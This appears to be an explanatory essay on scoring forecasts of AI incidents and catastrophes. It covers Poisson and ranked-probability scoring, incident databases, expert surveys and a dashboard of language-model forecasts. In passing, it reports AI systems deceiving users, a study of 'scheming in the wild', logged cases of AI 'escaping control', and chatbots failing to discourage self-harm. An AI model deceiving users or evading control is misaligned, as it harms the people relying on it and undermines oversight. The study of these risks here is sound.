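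Companies' own policies have called for less. OpenAI's 2023 framework listed forecasting as an aim, but the probabilities in the 2025 survey came from outsiders. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for informal forecasts of how likely further training was to improve a model's test results before the next round of tests. Such forecasts are useful for deciding when to test again, but they cover a much shorter period than the EU's estimate of when a model will reach a new tier.

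A developer that files an estimate under the code also helps decide whether its model has reached the tier, and may prefer to decide that it hasn't. Before the first deadline, the developer could name an outside test and an outside judge for each tier, and submit its yearly probabilities to someone who will keep the original numbers.

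## Scoring forecasts of AI incidents and catastrophes

Incidents recur, unlike the first arrival of a capability, so a scorer can compare forecasts of them with a count. Suppose serious incidents happen at random, at an average of 0.5 a month. The number in any month then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k incidents is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the average. The probability is 61% for no incidents, 30% for one, 7.6% for two and 1.4% for three or more.

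If AI incidents occur independently at a constant average rate of six a year, the most likely number in any month is zero, and that forecast is right 61% of the time. But forecasting zero every month means forecasting a year without incidents, which has only about a 0.25% chance (e^(−6)).

### Scoring the whole count

Suppose one forecaster expects 0.5 incidents a month and another expects 0.1. Both give "none" as the most likely count, so their hit rates are identical. A scorer can distinguish them only if each gives a probability for every possible count.

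The scorer can then use the log score or the ranked probability score (RPS), which is the CRPS for whole numbers:

RPS = Σ (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})², summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

F(k) is the forecast probability of at most k incidents, and y is the actual number. The first forecaster gives 60.7% to "at most zero" and 91.0% to "at most one". If one incident occurs, the score is 0.607² + (0.910 − 1)² plus a tiny remainder, or 0.376. Lower is better on both scores:

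| Incidents in the month | Chance, if the true average is 0.5 | Log score, expects 0.5 | Log score, expects 0.1 | RPS, expects 0.5 | RPS, expects 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.72 | 3.47 | 0.376 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 3.72 | 7.79 | 1.196 | 1.809 |
| Average over all counts | | 1.34 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.433 |

The forecaster who expects too few incidents scores better in most months but worse on average, and usually falls behind within a year. On the log score, the forecaster who expects 0.1 incidents a month is still ahead after twelve months only if there have been two incidents or fewer, which has a 6% chance.

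If six incidents occur, a forecast concentrated on five gets a much better ranked probability score (RPS) than a forecast concentrated on one, while the log score depends only on the probability given to six. The RPS is easier to defend when being off by one incident hardly matters.

### Clusters and severity

Some real counts look like the Poisson example. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied news-reported incidents with self-driving vehicles over 128 months. The average was 0.62 a month, and 57% of months had none. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the average, and here it was only slightly higher, at 0.75.

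They also show that a forecasting method not designed for counts can predict negative numbers of incidents. Their standard time-series model forecast 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. A bell curve with that interval puts about 18% of its probability below zero, where it can't improve the forecast's score because no outcome can fall there. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, also got negative forecasts when predicting how often people would report seeing particular software flaws, and turned to Poisson models instead.

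Other counts vary far more than a Poisson distribution predicts. An observatory run by the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience logged 158 cases of AI systems escaping control in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). If incidents were independent and occurred at a steady rate, that increase would be about seven standard deviations. One new product or one widely shared flaw can cause many incidents at once, and a burst of publicity can uncover many old ones.

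When incidents cluster, "none" is correct more often, but months with several incidents are also more likely. Suppose the expected number of incidents is 0.2 in nine months out of ten and 3.2 in the tenth, so the average is still 0.5 a month. Compared with a steady rate, the chance of a month without incidents rises from 61% to 74%, and the chance of three or more rises from 1.4% to 6.3%. If five incidents occur in one month, the penalty is 6.5 bits for a forecaster who allowed for bad months and 12.6 bits for one who assumed a steady rate. Forecasters can allow for clustering with a negative binomial distribution, which is a Poisson distribution whose average varies.

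Severity is even more uneven. Suppose 99% of incidents cost $1 million on average and 1% cost $1 billion. The expensive 1% account for 91% of the expected loss, but a year with six incidents has a 94% chance of including none of them. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) suggests a forecast with this shape for AI systems that lack a history. The forecast starts with the loss distribution of a similar older technology and adds a small probability of a draw from a much heavier tail. An expert has to guess that probability, which is the most important part of the forecast, until data arrive.

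Severity ratings can also mislead. Raters put 96% of the self-driving incidents in the two lowest classes and none in the highest, even though some had killed people, because the scale measured impact on national security. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) covers 1,498 incidents with separate ratings for ten kinds of harm. It uses only the order of the five severity levels, so it doesn't assume that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. A scorer can avoid the same assumption by asking forecasters to predict the number of incidents in each severity class.

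### What incident databases count

Two public databases supply most of the counts, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares how they work. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, where human editors sort them into incidents. It accepts alleged harms and near misses, and had 1,460 incidents when the paper was written. The monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

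Both definitions are broad. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. A forecast of total "AI incidents" based on this database counts such a case as much as a fatal crash.

A harm must pass six stages to enter a database. Someone must notice it, recognize AI's role, make a record and report it, and then the database's maintainers must find the report and judge it in scope. If 70% of the cases that reach each stage pass it, the database records 12% of harms. If the pass rate at one stage then rises to 90%, the count rises by 29% even though the number of harms hasn't changed.

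Some harms are more likely to be recorded than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on news over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce an event to report, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out about incidents involving children. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected posts about AI systems deceiving their users, concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate it found, but that only developers' internal records could show how much higher.

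California requires companies to report every self-driving vehicle collision within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the news-based record with a better one. The monthly correlation between the two was 0.12. After the company Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, the news-based count went up while Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero.

Mengesha and colleagues give an even starker example. They asked how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm:

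| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Cases described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and trend stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The second row rises sharply because a few 2025 entries summarize problems affecting thousands of people. The last row, extrapolated from figures published by OpenAI, suggests that harm grew by two thirds while the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, so each such conversation became roughly 45% less likely to lead to harm. Forecasts of more harm and of safer chatbots could therefore both be correct.

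To prevent this confusion, Mengesha and colleagues word every question as "Among [subjects] that [have some exposure], how many [harms] per [period]?" Asking for a separate forecast of the exposure helps with scoring, because a forecaster who correctly predicted one incident per million miles may still badly miss the total if companies drive three times as far as expected.

### Forecasts of incidents

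Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025. A Poisson forecast for 2025 with a mean of 233 would have been more than eight standard deviations too low. The Poisson distribution describes only random variation around a known rate, so a forecast also has to allow for uncertainty about the rate. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 435 incidents a month in the OECD monitor at the start of 2026.

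Forecasting platforms have begun to ask about AI incident totals. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), sponsored by the drug company Roche, asked about healthcare incidents from February to May 2026 as shown on the OECD's chart. The question names its source precisely, but it counts hazards together with incidents and doesn't say what happens if the OECD later revises the chart. Late reports can make a large difference, since the average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days. A fixed date for reading the chart would settle which version counts.

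Changes in disclosure can affect the number of reported incidents more than all other factors. In September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that raised the number of known incidents with AI agents from dozens to tens of thousands, most with no known harm. A question about "reported incidents" open that month would have tested whether forecasters foresaw the disclosure.

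Whether a larger disaster gets counted depends less on who is looking for it, but the thresholds in these questions need careful reading. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median forecasts of 62% from experts, 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. At $2.2 million per death, a rate the institute uses elsewhere, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths. The death threshold is therefore much lower than the damage threshold, so the 62% is mostly a forecast about accidents the size of a plane crash.

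The experts also estimated that, if such an event happens, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035 and a 25% chance it will happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this implies roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031, which is soon enough to score the forecast.

The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* seem much more worried. They rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them each a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The risks surely overlap, and losses that build up over years may count, but these estimates are still hard to reconcile with the other group's 15% chance of 50 deaths by 2031. By then it should be clearer which group was closer.

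### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by language models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains the method. AIRO uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with only one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Each week, every model does its own web research and then submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

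The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four. A "catastrophe" kills at least 10% of the world's population. Milder questions use a series of lower thresholds, each of which either deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage can meet, for example 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. The experts' figures come from a similar question to the panel:

| | AI-caused catastrophe, AIRO | AI-caused catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, experts |
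|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | | 0.04% | |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore at least three percentage points below the others, and it was close to the experts' forecasts. The median would still be 6% if Opus 5 had forecast one in a million.

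The forecasts also imply that the risk rises steeply, from 0.01% in the first year to about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030 and about 0.29% a year from then until 2050. So the first forecast to resolve provides the least evidence about the higher risks the models forecast for later years.

### A year without a catastrophe

Suppose AIRO gives an event a 0.01% chance of happening in the coming year and a more worried forecaster gives it 1%. If the event doesn't happen, AIRO had given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the other forecaster 99%, a ratio of 1.01. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour AIRO by 50.2% to 49.8%.

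If AIRO and the worried forecaster both kept their yearly probabilities unchanged, it would take about 230 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour AIRO by ten to one. A catastrophe would favour the worried forecaster by a hundred to one. Running the dashboard every week doesn't shorten the 230 years, because 52 forecasts about nearly the same year are hardly more informative than one.

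Even for somewhat smaller disasters, a decade of outcomes may do little to show which forecast is better. The survey by Williams and colleagues includes two estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, 0.3% and 1.5%. Ten years without such an epidemic would favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1.

### Scoring nearer and milder events

The catastrophe forecasts can't be scored in time, so people look for something else to check, and AIRO's lower thresholds are the obvious candidate. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) says one advantage of the dashboard is that we can observe smaller losses of money and life, and may learn something from them about larger ones.

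Such scores can show whether a forecaster is calibrated on events that kill a thousand people, but not how quickly the probability falls as the death toll grows. Suppose two forecasters agree on a 3% yearly chance of an AI disaster with at least 1,000 deaths. One thinks disasters become three times as rare with each tenfold increase in deaths, and the other thinks they become ten times as rare. For a disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, the first forecaster's yearly probability is 1 in 22,000 and the second's is 1 in 27 million. Their scores on the thousand-death question would be identical, no matter how many years it ran.

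Some members of the expert panel expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any disaster kills 10% of the population. If they are right, a forecaster who correctly predicts many medium-sized disasters may have less reason to expect one that large.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* measured how much near-term events would change people's minds. One group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their beliefs. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. The groups' disagreement is therefore not mainly about the next few years, and even a perfect score on forecasts for those years would leave most of it unresolved.

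### Agreement with other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of an outcome that isn't known yet. Each participant predicts the median forecast of a separate group with a good track record, and the organizers score the prediction by how close it comes. This lets them score forecasts about 2100 now and take points from careless participants.

When forecasters are scored on how well they predict a group's median forecast, their best answer depends on which group is chosen. According to Hadshar, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. An AI expert who agreed with the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction, but was scored on matching the superforecasters' 0.38%, would have done best to answer 0.38%. This scoring can show who understands how a well-informed group will read the evidence, but it also rewards people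 for sharing the group's errors. It gives someone with a new argument a reason to keep quiet about it when predicting the median.

Agreement among AI models deserves even less trust. Three of AIRO's four forecasts for 2050 are close together, but this may be because models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including the same published estimates of catastrophe.

### Consistency checks

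A scorer can check today whether a set of forecasts contradicts itself. The probability of an event by 2050 can't be lower than its probability by 2030, and an AI-caused catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. AIRO's published figures meet both conditions. The experts' overall forecast of 2% for 2050 also lies, as it should, between the 1% they gave if AI progress is slow and the 5% they gave if it is rapid.

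Conditional forecasts allow a finer check of a model's consistency. Their probability-weighted average must equal the unconditional forecast, so they can't all be higher than it. The AIRO models' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed that AI capabilities would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast for the following six months. If the risk averages 1.42 times the overall figure across the faster half of possible outcomes, it must average 0.58 times that figure across the slower half.

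Subtracting the forecast risk of AI-caused catastrophe from that of any catastrophe can also show where forecasts disagree. For 2050, this leaves 2.5 percentage points for catastrophes that AI doesn't cause in AIRO's forecasts, and 2.2 in the experts'. These figures are rough, because medians don't subtract exactly. The models' and experts' forecasts seem to be similar for war, disease and other non-AI causes, and to differ mainly for AI.

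Forecasts can pass every consistency check and still be wildly wrong. If a forecaster divided all of AIRO's probabilities by 1,000, the results would still rise with time, and AI would still account for only part of the total. Consistency checks are only good for finding forecasters who haven't thought the questions through.

### Causal risk models

A risk model breaks a catastrophe into steps and estimates each one. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modeling as both mapping the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how bad each path is. They object to treating an AI model's score on a dangerous-capability test as a measure of risk, because the score is an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood.

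Suppose ten groups a year try to cause a mass poisoning with an AI system's help. Each has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, then a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, a 10% chance of making the weapon work and a 5% chance of killing many people with it. The expected number of disasters is 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.001 a year. If the true probabilities are all twice as high, this estimate is too low by a factor of 16.

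Unlike the final number, some of the steps can be tested. Red teams can attack the safeguards, and trials like Active Site's can measure whether a novice does better in the laboratory with AI. Each result improves the estimate of one factor. But Touzet and colleagues list "validated mappings" from laboratory tests to real-world risk as work still to be done, so even a well-measured step may not accurately reflect real-world risk.

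Dependence between steps is harder to check. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will both fail 0.01% of the time if they are independent. If half the attacks that defeat the first also defeat the second, both will fail 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. Testing the listed steps also cannot reveal a path that nobody listed. A causal model is most useful for finding which step two forecasters disagree about and turning that step into a question that will resolve.

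### Should these probabilities guide policy?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past cases, and astronomers can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts from physics and past craters. Human extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no accepted theory, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement, and nobody can build a track record that shows whose judgement of such events is good. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject.

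Critics are right that forecasts of catastrophe lack a useful track record, because a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence about which of two low estimates was better. None of the substitutes for a track record fully solves this problem. Defenders of the forecasts reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement about the risk. A minister who calls the risk "negligible" and does nothing has also acted on an estimate, but nobody can compare that estimate with anyone else's or hold the minister to it. Defenders also value changes in the estimates more than their levels, because if the same panel doubles its estimate after some event, the change is informative even if both estimates are rough.

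How much the forecasts' unreliability matters depends on the policy. A rule requiring developers to report serious incidents costs little and is useful for other reasons, so it would be worth having whether the risk is the sceptics' 0.12% or the other group's 20%. For expensive measures, the decision can depend on the probability of catastrophe and on how much the measure would reduce it, which gets much less attention. At $2.2 million per death, a catastrophe that killed 800 million people would be a loss of about $1,760 trillion. By the action-threshold rule, a $1 trillion programme that halved the risk would be worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.11%. If the programme cut the risk by only a hundredth, the threshold would be 5.7%, so AIRO's 6% for 2050 would justify it but the experts' 2% would not. Forecasts of how well a policy would work are at least as uncertain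 as forecasts of the catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies equally to them.

In a discussion published in October 2026, Harford asks what such forecasts are for. He was writing after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said publicly that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford notes that people make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to decide what to do. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

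Harford's best example is a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still no help, because they hadn't asked whether the computing would happen on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government can't use a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050 to decide whether to spend its money on vaccines, on securing power grids or on controlling access to the most capable models. It needs a separate probability for each path to catastrophe.
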